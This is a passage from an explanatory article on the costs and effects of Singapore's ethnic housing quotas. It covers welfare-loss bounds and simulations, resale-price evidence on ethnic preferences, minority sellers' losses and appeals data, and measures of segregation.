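After the planner has done this for every group and block, Chinese households keep at least 87 per cent of their original welfare, Malay households at least 25 per cent and Indian/Others at least 15 per cent. Total welfare is therefore at least 15 per cent of the original, and the best capped allocation is at least as good as this one. This means the price of diversity for Singapore is at most 1/0.15, or about 6.67. The earlier version by Benabbou and colleagues mistakenly has the sum of the three caps in the denominator, which gives 1/1.27, but the price of diversity can't be less than 1.

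Caps can reduce total welfare by a factor of 6.67, but only in an extreme case. Suppose 100 Indian/Others households want to live in the same block of 100 flats, and no household places any value on any other flat in the sale. Without caps, all 100 get a flat there, but with caps only 15 do.

The ratio of the highest possible total welfare without caps to the highest possible with them has a limit because the caps are percentages. If a planner admitted only one household from each group to each block, whatever the block's size, the ratio could grow without end. For example, if each group had 100 households and wanted a different block of 100 flats, only one household per group would get a flat it valued, and the ratio would be 100. With percentages, the planner controls the worst case by choosing the smallest cap. When HDB raised the Indian/Others block cap from 13 to 15 per cent in 2010,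 the limit fell from about 7.69 to 6.67, but the higher cap allowed more clustering.

The second limit depends on how evenly the groups benefit. Benabbou and colleagues start from the best allocation without caps and divide each group's average welfare by the average for all households, counting households that get no flat as zero. The lowest of these ratios is β. If every group benefits equally on average, β is 1, and if one group gets only half the overall average, β is at most 0.5.

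A group that makes up 13.4 per cent of households must then have at least β × 13.4 per cent of the total welfare, and the cutting-back argument shows that it keeps at least its cap's share of that. With the population shares from Singapore's 2010 census, the part of total welfare that survives is at least

β × (0.87 × 0.741 + 0.25 × 0.134 + 0.15 × 0.125) ≈ 0.70β.

The price of diversity is therefore at most about 1.43/β. If the groups benefit equally, the caps can't reduce total welfare by more than about 30 per cent. The 1.43/β limit is lower than 6.67 when β is above about 0.22.

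Chinese households account for most of the 0.70, since they make up nearly three-quarters of the population and have the highest cap. Minorities could therefore lose heavily even when the figure for the whole population looks reassuring. An overall loss of 30 per cent could combine losses of 13 per cent for Chinese households, 75 per cent for Malay households and 85 per cent for Indian/Others.

Both limits are worst cases, and the actual loss of welfare may be far smaller. If every household valued all flats equally, a planner could meet the caps by spreading the groups evenly across the blocks, with no loss of welfare, although the second limit would still be 1.43.

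### An example with two blocks

Suppose HDB sells two blocks, A and B, with 100 flats each, to 150 Chinese and 50 Malay households. Forty Malay and 60 Chinese households prefer A, while the other 10 Malay and 90 Chinese prefer B. Each household values a flat in its preferred block at 1 and a flat in the other block at 0.6. Without caps, every household gets its first choice, so total welfare is 200. Block A is 40 per cent Malay and block B is 10 per cent.

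With a Malay cap of 25 per block and no cap on Chinese households, 15 of the Malay households who prefer A have to move to B. To make room for them, 15 Chinese households who prefer B move to A. Each of these 30 households loses 0.4, so total welfare falls from 200 to 188, and the price of diversity is 200/188, about 1.06. That is well below the two theoretical limits for this example, 4 and 1.23.

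The average loss is larger for Malay households, because the same number of households move from each group but there are three times as many Chinese households. Among the Malay households, 35 of 50 (70 per cent) get their first choice, compared with 135 of the 150 Chinese households (90 per cent). The average loss is 0.12 for a Malay household and 0.04 for a Chinese one.

The result changes if households value the other block less than half as much as their preferred one. Suppose it is worth 0.4. Housing a Malay household in B adds 0.4 to total welfare compared with leaving it without a flat. But a Chinese household has to move from B to A to make room, which lowers total welfare by 0.6. A planner who maximises total welfare therefore leaves 15 Malay households without a flat and 15 flats in A empty, although she could have housed everyone.

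| | No cap | Cap, other block worth 0.6 | Cap, other block worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 200 | 188 | 185 |
| Price of diversity | 1 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Average welfare, Malay households | 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Average welfare, Chinese households | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Malay households without a flat | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The price of diversity is nearly the same in the last two columns, even though in one of them the entire welfare loss falls on 15 Malay households who get nothing. The measure adds up welfare without regard to who receives it, so a low value doesn't show that a cap treats the groups evenly.

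*Fairness Towards Groups of Agents in the Allocation of Indivisible Items* suggests that an agency like HDB could try to distribute total utility fairly across ethnic groups instead of imposing quotas. In the two-block example, however, the allocation without caps already gives both groups an average utility of 1. That approach would leave block A 40 per cent Malay, so it could not replace a policy meant to mix the blocks.

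HDB allocates flats by ballot rather than through a planner, so the outcome also depends on the order of the queue. Suppose again that a flat in the block a household doesn't prefer is worth 0.6 to it. If the last 15 households in the queue are Chinese households who prefer B, the 15 Malay households who can't get into A have already taken flats in B. The last 15 then move into A, everyone has a flat and welfare is 188. But if the last 15 are Malay households who prefer A, A is closed to them and B is full. They get nothing, 15 flats in A stay empty and welfare is 185. Only Malay households can miss out in this example, since A always has room for Chinese ones. Without the cap, everyone would get their first choice whatever the order.

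### The Singapore simulations

To estimate how much total welfare might be lost to caps in a realistic sale, Benabbou and colleagues collected data on nine projects that HDB advertised in the second and third quarters of 2017. The projects had 94 to 249 flats each and 1,350 in total. The researchers simulated one pool of 1,350 applicants (1,000 Chinese, 180 Malay and 170 Indian/Others households) and another of 3,000 in almost the same proportions. They treated each project as a single block and applied the EIP's block caps to it.

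The researchers had no data on how much applicants valued the flats, so they invented four sets of preferences. In the first, each household wants to live near a spot chosen at random on the island. In the second, all members of an ethnic group want to live near the same random spot. In the third, each household picks one of Singapore's 55 planning areas and is more likely to pick one where more of its own group live. It approves of every project within a set distance, between 5 and 10 kilometres, and places no value on the rest. In the fourth, each household wants a flat whose monthly cost is as close as possible to a third of its salary. The researchers draw these salaries around each group's actual average.

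For each set, they compared three allocations: the best without caps, the best with caps, and the result of a simplified ballot with caps. The simplified ballot works like HDB's but leaves out the priority schemes and repeat rounds. They generated 100 cases for each setting and averaged the ballot's results over 100 orders. The table gives the results with 1,350 applicants.

| What households want | Price of diversity | Welfare under the capped ballot, as a share of the best without caps |
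|---|---|---|
| To live near a random spot | Almost exactly 1 | At least 84% |
| To live near a spot that their whole group prefers | 1.06 to 1.20 | At least 79% |
| Any project near an area where their group lives | Almost 1 | At least 87% |
| A flat that costs a third of their salary | Almost 1 | 35% to 98% |

The caps reduced total welfare noticeably only when households' preferences closely followed ethnicity. In the first set of preferences, the households who want a given project are a random sample of the population, and every cap is above the group's population share, so the caps seldom bind. When they do, the planner can find another household that wants the flat almost as much. In the second set, an entire ethnic group competes for the same projects. When location mattered most, total welfare without caps was 1.20 times total welfare with them, a loss of about 17 per cent. The ratio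 was 1.06 when the researchers added more random variation to households' preferences.

The ballot lost much more welfare than the planner in some cases. With 3,000 applicants and the first set of preferences, it achieved as little as 65 per cent of the best welfare without caps, a bigger loss than the second limit on the price of diversity allows. The proof still holds, because it covers only the best capped allocation. The loss was probably so large because a planner can pick the 1,350 applicants who value the flats most, whereas the ballot takes whoever comes first. With the third set of preferences, the ballot achieved practically 100 per cent, because households either approve of a flat or don't, and the total is the same whichever approving household gets it.

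The lowest figure, 35 per cent, comes from the fourth set of preferences and probably reflects the formula more than it reflects Singapore. The formula makes a flat's value proportional to 1 divided by the square of the gap between its cost and a third of the household's salary. A household with an almost exact match therefore places nearly all its value on that one flat, and loses nearly everything if someone else takes it. In the 35 per cent case, salaries within a group had a standard deviation of only about S$7 a month. When everyone in a group earned exactly the same, the ballot achieved 98 per cent.

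### What the ballot's loss includes

Benabbou and colleagues compare the capped ballot with a planner who is not bound by the caps and who accounts for how strongly households want each flat. The difference in welfare therefore combines the effect of the caps with the effect of ignoring these preferences. To isolate the effect of the caps, they would have to compare the ballot with and without them, a comparison they leave to future research.

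When the price of diversity is almost 1 and the ballot still loses 16 per cent, most of the loss can't come from the caps' effect on the best possible allocation. But the caps could still improve or worsen the ballot's result. In the two-block example they worsened it, since without them everyone got their first choice whatever the order of the queue.

A cap can also raise total welfare. Suppose block A has two free flats and may take only one more Chinese household. Two Chinese households are first in the queue and value A at 1 and B at 0.9. A Malay household behind them values A at 1 and B at 0. Without the cap, the Chinese households take both flats in A, the Malay household gets nothing it values, and total welfare is 2. With the cap, the second Chinese household goes to B, the Malay household gets A, and total welfare is 2.9. A cap can never raise the total achieved by a planner who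 knows every household's values, but it can raise the total in a ballot by keeping a flat free for a household that would lose more by missing out on it.

### The Chicago simulations

Benabbou and colleagues ran a similar test on Chicago's magnet schools, which admit many of their pupils by lottery and divide places among the city's four neighbourhood tiers. They estimated that 37 schools had 2,261 first-grade places and simulated pools of 2,261 and 5,000 pupils. Each simulated pupil preferred schools near a randomly chosen census tract in their own tier. Pupils could apply to at most 20 schools, so the researchers gave no value to any school a pupil ranked below 20th. Each tier could take at most 25 per cent of the places in a school.

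These caps are tighter than Singapore's. The three EIP block caps add up to 127 per cent, so a block can fill with many different mixes of households. Chicago's four add up to exactly 100 per cent, so a school is full only if every tier takes its whole quarter. The smaller pool had 613 pupils from Tier 1 and 622 from Tier 2, but neither tier could take more than 565 places across the city. At least 105 of these pupils went without a place, while the same number of places stayed empty because Tiers 3 and 4 had too few pupils to fill theirs. The actual system passes a tier's unfilled places on to the others, so the simulation is stricter than the real rule.

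The limits on the price of diversity are also higher. The smallest cap is 25 per cent, so the first limit is 4 and the second is 4/β, which is never lower. In the simulations, the caps reduced total welfare by less as the researchers added random variation to pupils' tastes, because where pupils wanted to go then depended less on their tier. The lottery's loss also shrank, but it remained high in every setting and was larger with 5,000 pupils than with 2,261. As in Singapore, this loss includes the effects of both the caps and the random order.

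### How far the simulated preferences can be trusted

These simulations use real locations, numbers of flats and average salaries, but not real preferences. Benabbou and colleagues describe the first two sets of Singapore preferences as extremes, one with no link between ethnicity and taste and one with an artificially strong link, and expect real preferences to fall between them. On that view, 1 to 1.20 is a plausible range for the price of diversity in a sale like the one they modelled, but not an estimate of it.

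Two choices in the simulations may understate the welfare lost to the caps. In the third set of preferences, households favour areas where their group lived in 2015. By then the EIP had been spreading the groups out for 26 years, so these areas may reflect where the caps allowed people to live as well as where they wanted to live. The simulations also apply each cap to a whole project, whereas HDB applies it to each block. A project can stay below the Malay cap while one of its blocks exceeds it. If households care which block they live in, for instance because relatives live there, separate caps for each block would reduce welfare more than the simulated caps do.

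Benabbou and colleagues would ideally learn applicants' preferences from large national surveys. Wong's estimates also avoid invented preferences, because they use the flats that people bought.

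## What resale data show about costs and preferences

Maisy Wong, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied which neighbours Singaporeans prefer from the flats they bought and the prices they paid. Her method relies on a side effect of the caps. Once a block reaches a cap, a Chinese buyer and a Malay buyer can face different prices for identical flats on the same floor.

### One block, two prices

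Suppose a block has reached the Chinese cap. Chinese buyers would pay S$420,000 for a flat there, while Malay and Indian buyers would pay S$400,000. Every owner would ask for S$420,000 if there were no cap. Under the cap, a Chinese owner can still get that price, but a Malay owner may not sell to a Chinese buyer and has to accept S$400,000.

Normally, arbitrage would close the gap, as people bought at the lower price and sold at the higher one. That can't happen here because a Chinese household may not buy the Malay owner's flat, and any other household that buys it faces the same restriction when it sells.

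The price gap appears only if the excluded group would pay more than the groups that may still buy. If Malay buyers would also pay S$420,000, the Malay owner gets the same price as her Chinese neighbour. If they would pay S$430,000, she would sell to one of them even without the cap. A price gap at a cap is therefore evidence that the groups value the block differently.

The other caps work the same way. In a block at the Malay cap, Malay buyers can buy only from Malay owners. If Malay buyers are the most eager to live there, Malay owners may get a higher price, while Chinese and Indian owners may get a lower one.

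### Matching phonebook names to ethnic groups

HDB published the price of every resale but not the ethnicity of the buyer or seller. Wong collected 23,199 resale prices from April 2005 to March 2006, along with each block's monthly quota status. She matched the names in the 2005 phonebook to ethnic groups by hand to find out who lived where. Chinese names are the easiest to recognise because the surnames are distinctive. Malay names are mostly Muslim, and many Indian Muslims have similar names, so her Malay and Indian figures are less accurate.

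She classified 588,550 of the 589,760 listings at HDB addresses by ethnicity. Of these, 79 per cent were Chinese, 13 per cent Malay and 8 per cent Indian, close to the 77, 14 and 8 per cent in the 2000 census. She then looked for the same names in the 2006 phonebook and found 20,572 households that had moved to a different postal code, and which of 170 neighbourhoods they had chosen.

She still couldn't match prices to households, so she estimated the price each group paid by comparing blocks within the same neighbourhood. If flats cost more in blocks where more of the arriving households were Chinese, she attributed the difference to Chinese buyers.

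### Prices near the caps

Constrained and unconstrained blocks may differ in much besides the cap, so Wong used only sales in blocks where a group's share was within 10 percentage points of its cap. She let prices vary smoothly with that share and attributed any remaining difference in constrained blocks to the cap. The table gives her estimates for the average price in a constrained block, before and after adjusting for the building's age, the mix of flat sizes, the town and the month.

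| Cap that binds | Price gap | Price gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +8.2% | +5.1% |
| Malay | −3.9% | −2.7% |
| Indian/Others | −2.8% | −3.3% |

Wong's first paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2013, gives the range as 3 to 8 per cent. *Estimating the distortionary effects of ethnic quotas in Singapore using housing transactions* (Wong 2014) puts it at 3 to 5 per cent, close to the adjusted column. The 8 per cent figure partly reflects differences between the blocks, so 5 per cent is the better estimate for the Chinese cap. The average price across neighbourhoods was about S$239,000 at the time, so 5 per cent came to roughly S$12,000. Wong's 2013 working paper of the same title also found that flats in constrained blocks took 1 to 1.4 months longer to sell.

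Minority owners can lose from the Chinese cap even though its figure is positive, because the figures are averages over all sales in a block, and most owners in a Chinese-constrained block are Chinese. Suppose similar flats elsewhere sell for S$400,000. If 87 Chinese owners sell at S$426,000 and 13 minority owners sell at S$380,000, the average is about S$420,000, or 5 per cent higher, although each minority owner has lost 5 per cent. Wong expected the averages to be negative for the Malay and Indian/Others caps because most owners in those blocks belong to other groups and can't sell to the buyers who would pay the most.

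To test whether the groups paid different prices, Wong looked at who had moved into each neighbourhood. In neighbourhoods at the Chinese cap, average prices were about 1.5 per cent lower for each extra percentage point of Malays among the households moving in. She estimated this relationship for two groups of buyers at each of the three caps. Five of the six estimates were negative, as her account predicts, but several were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

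The estimates don't come from a true experiment. Blocks reach a cap because people chose to live there, so a block just above the cap may have something, such as a nearby temple, that a block just below it lacks. Data from before 1989 could have settled the matter, but Wong had none. In the second paper, she tests whether households sorted themselves around the caps and concludes that such selection "cannot fully explain" the results, so it may explain part of them. The estimate for the Indian/Others cap is the weakest. It was no longer statistically significant when she let the relationship between price and ethnic share differ above and below the cap.

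The sales are also two decades old. The property economist Sing Tien Foo has since analysed resale prices by the ethnicity of both buyer and seller. In *Mix, Match, and Market*, an NUS Business School podcast episode, he discusses which pairings sell at a premium and which at a discount.

### Schelling's externality

Price gaps suggest that ethnic groups want different neighbourhoods, but people wouldn't necessarily be better off if everyone moved where they liked. A household that moves changes the ethnic mix of both the neighbourhood it leaves and the one it joins. This is an externality, because it affects the household's old and new neighbours and the household has no reason to take that effect into account.

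Suppose neighbourhoods A and B each have 100 homes, 20 of them occupied by Malay households. Every Malay household would most like to live in a neighbourhood that is 28 per cent Malay, and the further a neighbourhood's share is from that, the less the household likes it. Chinese households in this example don't mind the mix and will swap flats with anyone.

One Malay household moves from A to B. B is now 21 per cent Malay, so the household is closer to its ideal. A has fallen to 19 per cent, which gives the next household more reason to leave. The moves continue until all 40 Malay households live in B. Their neighbourhood is now 40 per cent Malay, 12 points above their ideal, whereas they began 8 points below it. All of them are worse off, although each move made sense to the household that made it. No household will move back alone, because it would be the only Malay household in A.

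With the EIP's neighbourhood cap of 22 per cent, the moves stop after two households, leaving the 40 Malay households on average about as close to their ideal as when they began. Wong, in *Do people tend to live within their own ethnic groups*, a summary for general readers, credits Schelling with showing that quotas could coordinate people's choices and so produce a mixed outcome they wouldn't reach on their own. The price of diversity doesn't count this benefit.

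The example depends on the preferences it assumes. If Malay households most preferred a 60 per cent share, the same cap would keep them from having it.

### Separating neighbours from amenities

To estimate real preferences, Wong built a model in which each household gives every neighbourhood a score and picks the highest. The score depends on school awards, distance to the nearest subway station, the age of the buildings, the size of the flats and the price the household's group pays. It also includes a personal element and two terms for the ethnic mix:

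b₁ × s − b₂ × s²

Here s is the share of residents who belong to the household's own group. With the first term alone, a household would always want more of its own group or always want fewer. The squared term lets it want more up to a point and fewer after that.

A Chinese household may choose a Chinese area for its neighbours or for its amenities, such as a temple or a kindergarten that teaches in Chinese. Records of where people moved can't separate these motives, so a researcher who ignores amenities will overestimate how much Chinese households want Chinese neighbours. Wong can also use prices, because the caps let them differ by group. Suppose two neighbourhoods are both 85 per cent Chinese, but Chinese buyers pay more than others in only one of them. That neighbourhood probably has something else that Chinese households value.

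But amenities also affect where the caps bind, so Wong needed differences in the caps that were unrelated to amenities. She first predicted each neighbourhood's ethnic mix from factors she assumed were unrelated to its own unobserved amenities. One was whether it lay east of the Malay settlements in the colonial town plan of the 1820s, because most Malay-constrained neighbourhoods are still in the east. Others were features of neighbourhoods 1 to 7 kilometres away, such as flat size. Malay households are larger on average, so they tend to choose an area with big flats if the surrounding areas have small ones.

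Wong then applied the official limits to the predicted mix to find where the caps were likely to bind. She checked this step by repeating it with false limits three points above and below the real ones. The false limits should have no predictive power of their own, and for the Chinese cap they had none that was significant. The check was inconclusive for the other two caps, so the results for the Chinese cap are the best supported.

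### How many neighbours of their own group people want

Wong found that Chinese, Malay and Indian households all want some neighbours from their own group, but prefer newcomers from other groups once they have enough. Their preference for a neighbourhood follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as their own group's share, s, grows. It peaks where s = b₁ ÷ 2b₂. The peak is 52 per cent for Chinese households (b₁ = 10.26, b₂ = 9.95), 28 per cent for Malay households (b₁ = 22.27, b₂ = 39.9) and 12 per cent for Indian households (b₁ = 61.7, b₂ = 253).

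| Group | Preferred share | Average share in a neighbourhood | Value of one more percentage point of own group, in an average neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 52% | 79% | −0.15 km |
| Malay | 28% | 13% | +0.33 km |
| Indian | 12% | 8% | +0.59 km |

The last column gives preferences in distance to the subway, because Wong's estimate of how much price matters was too imprecise to express them in dollars. In an average neighbourhood, a Malay household would live a third of a kilometre further from the station to have one more percentage point of Malay neighbours, while a Chinese household would want to be closer to the station to make up for more Chinese neighbours. Indian households' preferences change fastest as their share of residents rises. At 2 per cent, they would live 1.43 kilometres further away for one more point of Indian neighbours, but at 21 per cent they would want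 to be 1.24 kilometres closer to make up for it.

The peaks are also imprecise. The data support a decline in Chinese households' preference above 59 per cent and in Indian households' above 17 per cent. For Malay households, the decline is not statistically significant even at 98 per cent, so there may be no decline. Wong cites a survey of 191 movers by the geographer Sin, published in 2002, which found Malays more inclined than the other groups to move to places where they were already overrepresented.

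If the peaks are roughly right, the caps stop some Malay and Indian households from having as many neighbours of their own group as they would like, but are very unlikely to do the same to Chinese households. The Malay neighbourhood cap of 22 per cent is below the Malay peak, and the Indian/Others cap of the time, 10 per cent, was below the Indian one. The Chinese cap of 84 per cent is far above the share that Chinese households like best.

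This makes it puzzling that 9 per cent of neighbourhoods were at the Chinese cap in an average month. Wong concludes that Chinese households move to these neighbourhoods for the amenities and accept more Chinese neighbours than they would otherwise choose. If so, the government could also encourage mixing by placing amenities where it wants people to live. The minister considered this in January 1989 but preferred quotas, calling the alternative "risky" and "slow".

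Income, which the model leaves out, could explain part of the pattern. Chinese residents had a median monthly income of S$2,335 in 2000, compared with S$1,790 for Malays, so an apparent taste for Chinese areas may reflect who can afford them. Wong replies that if income were the whole explanation, every group would prefer to live among Chinese households, and Malay and Indian buyers wouldn't pay more than Chinese buyers in areas that have reached the cap for their own group. Her estimates suggest that they do pay more. Her results also cover only buyers of resale flats, and households with the strongest ethnic preferences may have moved to private housing to avoid the caps.

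### How close Singapore came to the first best

Wong used these preferences to find the first best, the distribution of households from each group that would maximise total welfare, counting each household's effect on its neighbours. She held each neighbourhood's other attractions fixed in this calculation, then compared the result with where people lived in 2005.

About a third of neighbourhoods were within one standard deviation of their first-best share: 32 per cent for the Chinese share, 35 per cent for the Malay share and 31 per cent for the Indian share. One standard deviation is 7 percentage points for the Chinese and Malay shares and 3 for the Indian share. This is a fairly loose standard, since a neighbourhood with a first-best Chinese share of 74 per cent would count as close anywhere from 67 to 81 per cent. Some first-best neighbourhoods also exceeded the caps, so a planner bound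 by the same limits everywhere could not have reached the first best.

The 2005 comparison can't show whether the EIP brought Singapore closer to the first best, because Wong had no neighbourhood data from before 1989. She did find earlier figures for three towns, each known for one ethnic group.

| Town and group | 1988 | 1998 | First best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redhill, Chinese | 87% | 84% | 74% |
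| Bedok, Malay | 59% | 19% | 17% |
| Yishun, Indian | 24% | 11% | 7% |

Bedok and Yishun moved most of the way to the first best in ten years, while Redhill hardly changed. Wong suggests that Chinese households stayed in Redhill because it has many temples and is close to Chinatown. She treats the improvement as an upper limit on the quotas' effect, because very segregated towns would probably have become more mixed even without quotas.

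The Bedok figure for 1988 is also doubtful. The minister expected the town's Malay share to reach only 30 per cent by 1991, so it can't have been 59 per cent in 1988. Wong's table cites a newspaper report from 7 January 1989, the day after the minister's speech to community leaders. The 59 per cent may refer to recent purchases or to one part of the town. If so, it doesn't measure the same thing as the later figure of 19 per cent, and the apparent fall overstates the change.

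Wong doesn't calculate the policy's overall gain or loss, because she would need to know where people would have lived without it, and a model in which people care about their neighbours allows several answers. In the example with neighbourhoods A and B, all the Malay households could just as easily have ended up in A, and economists have no agreed way to choose between such outcomes. She also assumes that preferences stayed the same. If 16 years of mixed housing had made people more comfortable with mixed neighbourhoods, the first best she calculated for 2005 would be more mixed than the one for 1988. Her calculation also holds school quality fixed, although a change in who lives in a neighbourhood could affect its schools.

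### The burden on minority sellers

A binding cap hurts owners who lose potential buyers, and it hurts minority owners in blocks at the Chinese cap the most. The Ministry of National Development acknowledged in July 2021 that sellers of every race might have to lower their price or wait longer, and that the effect on each non-Chinese seller was larger when the Chinese cap had been reached.

Leong writes that sellers in popular, mostly Chinese estates such as Bishan, Ang Mo Kio and Queenstown expect high prices, but the minority households allowed to buy from minority owners have less money to spend. Minority owners therefore wait longer to sell, and some have had to accept offers well below the usual price in the same block. On this account, part of the price gap comes from differences in income rather than preferences, but sellers lose the same amount whatever the cause.

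The cap also costs Chinese buyers money, because they compete for the flats that Chinese owners are selling. This benefits those owners, so the same cap can raise one neighbour's sale price and lower another's.

### Appeals and buybacks

Each time HDB waives the Chinese cap for a seller, the block's Chinese share can rise further. On 8 March 2022 the government added another option, set out in the Ministry of National Development's *More Support for Flat Owners Constrained by the Ethnic Integration Policy* (2022), under which HDB may buy the flat itself. Owners must have held the flat for at least ten years and tried to sell it at a reasonable price for a period HDB puts at about six months. They must also keep monthly records of listings and viewings, and can base their asking price on recent sales within 200 metres.

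HDB then appoints a licensed valuer, decides on a fair price and makes an offer. The owner has three months to accept, and if she doesn't, she can't use the scheme for another 12 months. HDB later sells the flat to the public at a subsidised price, subject to the caps in force at that time.

How much the scheme helps depends on how HDB sets the price. If the valuer prices the flat as though anyone could buy it, HDB takes on the whole cost of the cap. If the valuer prices it for only the buyers the cap allows, the owner avoids the wait but still bears the loss. The ministry's announcement refers only to "established valuation principles", which could mean either.

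Few owners have used the buyback scheme. According to the minister's answer in the Leader of the Opposition's *Applications under Scheme to Buy Back Units from Ethnic Integration Policy-Constrained Flat* (2023), HDB received 411 appeals over the EIP in 2022, the scheme's first year, and granted 128, including four buybacks. Most of the others failed because the owners had not tried to sell regularly or had owned their flats for less than ten years. The Ministry of National Development (2023) gave the ethnic breakdown of the successful appeals and later (2024) extended the figures to November 2024.

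| | Chinese | Malay | Indian/Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals, 2022 | about 58 | about 103 | about 251 | 411 |
| Granted | 7 | 29 | 92 | 128 |
| Appeals, January 2023 to November 2024 | 137 | 173 | 383 | 693 |
| Granted | 26 | 48 | 137 | 211 |
| Of these, buybacks | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

HDB granted about 30 per cent of appeals in both periods, up from 21 per cent in 2020, but bought only 12 flats in nearly three years. The Ministry of National Development (2024) said HDB owned about 150 flats that it had bought back under the scheme or acquired compulsorily, so nearly all must have been compulsory acquisitions. In February 2026, Leong wrote that the scheme's effect "remains to be evaluated".

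The appeals confirm that the burden falls mainly on minorities. Chinese residents make up nearly three-quarters of the population but made a fifth of the appeals from 2023 onwards. Relative to their numbers, Malays appealed about seven times as often as Chinese residents, and Indian/Others about 16 times as often. The comparison is rough, since Chinese residents may be more likely to live in private housing. It also doesn't explain why Indian/Others owners appealed so much more often than Malay owners, who face the same restriction under the Chinese cap.

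Iau (2023) reported in *Nearly a third of ethnic quota appeals for HDB flats successful* that K. Shanmugam, the law and home affairs minister, put these sales at 1.5 per cent of resale flats in 2022. He was probably counting appeals, since 411 appeals at that share would imply about 27,400 resales, a plausible annual total. If so, the figure leaves out owners who accepted a lower price without appealing and those who gave up trying to sell.

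### The dispute over fairness to sellers

Pritam Singh, then Leader of the Opposition, said in June 2021 that the EIP placed a "direct and real" financial burden on minorities (Chiew, 2021, *Ethnic Integration Policy for public housing*). His Workers' Party had gone further in 2011, according to a government speaker in *Take-up Rate by Malay/Muslims of Existing National Financial and Estate Planning Programmes* (Leader of the Opposition, 2021). The speaker said the party had called the quotas unnecessary and objected that they kept young Malay and Indian families from buying near their parents. He or she replied that the quotas could also keep Chinese families from doing so. By July 2021, Singh was praising the minister's answer as the most nuanced he had heard because it recognised that some people "actually pay a price" (Daud, 2021, *Desmond Lee, Indranee Rajah & Pritam Singh debate merits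 of EIP*).

The government's main economic defence is that a seller's loss may benefit the buyer, so a minority household that buys cheaply in a constrained block and later sells cheaply may lose nothing overall. The ministry accepted that this "brings little comfort" to owners who paid full price, either to HDB or on the resale market before the cap was reached, and then have to sell at a discount. It also acknowledged that these owners may feel it unfair to bear the cost of a policy that benefits everyone. It defended the policy partly by citing a recent survey in which more than 60 per cent of Singaporeans, with similar support in every ethnic group, agreed that the quotas were an important way to promote integration.

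The writer Sudhir Vadaketh argues in *How structural racism penalises minorities* (2021) that the EIP is structural racism because it costs families money on the basis of race, in a country where much of a family's wealth is in its flat. He accepts that the policy had no racist intent and probably penalises only a small group of sellers. He adds that the owners who lose are often poorer families who bought new flats from HDB, while the minority buyers who gain are those who can afford the resale market.

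His argument holds for the first owner but is weaker for later ones. He writes that the resale buyer's flat also has a lower rate of return than a Chinese family's. But if a flat always sells for 5 per cent less than it would without the cap, a household that buys and sells at that discount earns the same percentage return as anyone else. The household still waits longer for a buyer, and it earns less if the discount has grown since it bought.

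Vadaketh's example also places the Malay owner's loss in the wrong type of block. He adds the highest estimates, 8 and 4 per cent, and applies the total to a S$400,000 flat, so that a Malay owner in a Malay-constrained block gets S$48,000 less than a Chinese owner in a Chinese-constrained block. But that Malay owner may sell to anyone, and the lower average price in Malay-constrained blocks comes mostly from sales by other groups. The Malay owners who lose are those in Chinese-constrained blocks, and Wong's averages don't measure how much they lose.

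In August 2024 the government issued a correction order to Shaik Amar, a property agent. According to the journalist Wong Pei Ting (2024), in *How the Ethnic Integration Policy benefits all S'poreans*, Amar had suggested in a video that the EIP was unfair because minority owners would probably have to give steep discounts. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) describes the false claim as the claim that the policy offered "no benefit" to minorities, which is a separate issue from the size of the discounts.

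In July 2021, Members of Parliament asked for the size of this effect, including the median gap between sale prices and valuations in each of the previous three years. Ministry of National Development (2021) gave no figure and said the effect was hard to isolate, since prices also depend on a flat's location, height, condition and time of sale. Members also proposed subsidies for eligible buyers, a shared fund to cover sellers' losses and a discount on the levy that some sellers owe when they buy a second subsidised flat. The ministry said it would consider the suggestions but that any measure had to apply to all races. It doubted that the levy was a suitable tool.

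Wong had the same problem and handled it by comparing similar flats, but she had to infer ethnicity from a phonebook. HDB knows the ethnicity of both buyer and seller, so it could make the comparison directly. It doesn't publish those records, or a list of which blocks have reached which caps. Melissa Zhu filled in HDB's online form for every block in Singapore in June 2024, once as a seller from each ethnic group, to find out whom each owner could sell to. She did this for Kontinentalist's data-journalism project *Singapore's divisive ethnic-based housing policy*.

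## Ethnic integration as a goal, and whether quotas achieve it

The government justifies imposing these costs on sellers by arguing that the caps promote integration. Politicians and researchers use that word for several goals, and a cap could achieve one without helping another. Dhanabalan wanted to stop enclaves from forming. Edward Ti told SMU City Perspectives that the policy tries to make people "colour blind" and so remove one reason to fight. Leong hopes for meaningful day-to-day encounters between neighbours. The table lists five goals and ways to measure each.

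| Goal | What it requires | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| No enclaves | No group far exceeds its usual share of any block or neighbourhood | Highest share in any block; dissimilarity index |
| Everyday contact | Households from different groups meet | Exposure index; phone location records; questions about friends |
| Trust between groups | People think well of other groups | Survey questions; tests of automatic associations |
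| Equal public investment | Minorities have schools, transport and upkeep as good as everyone else's | Spending per resident; distance to a station; school results |
| National identity | People feel they belong to the country as well as to their group | National language spoken at home; intermarriage; children's names |

A cap directly affects only the first goal. It leads to contact only if neighbours meet, and to trust only if those meetings go well. It may protect public investment because a government can't easily neglect a minority's schools and stations if everyone else uses them too. But a government could invest equally in separate districts, so protecting investment doesn't strictly require mixing.

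National surveys can't isolate the caps' effect on trust. The Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Survey on Race, Religion, and Language* (2019) compares answers from 2013 and 2018. By 2013 the caps had covered all public housing for more than 20 years, so the researchers had no uncapped estates for comparison.

### The dissimilarity index

The usual measure of residential segregation is the dissimilarity index, D. For Malay and Chinese households it is

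D = ½ × Σ | mᵢ/M − cᵢ/C |

Here mᵢ and cᵢ are the numbers of Malay and Chinese households in block i, M and C are the totals for the area, and Σ sums the gaps over all blocks. D is 0 if both groups are spread across the blocks in the same proportions and 1 if they share no block.

In the two-block example used earlier to show the welfare cost of a cap, block A has 40 of the 50 Malay households without the cap, or 0.8 of them, and 60 of the 150 Chinese households, or 0.4. Block B has the other 0.2 and 0.6. The index is

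½ × ( |0.8 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.6| ) = 0.40

With a Malay cap of 25 per block, and every household housed, each block has half of each group and D falls to 0.

D is also the share of one group that would have to move to even out the distribution. If 20 of the 50 Malay households moved from A to B, both blocks would be 25 per cent Malay, but B would need 120 flats. If each block kept its 100 flats, 15 Malay households would have to swap with 15 Chinese ones, as they do under the cap.

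The index counts only people who have a home. In the version of the example where 15 Malay households go without a flat, D falls to 0.31, so the blocks look more integrated partly because those households are missing.

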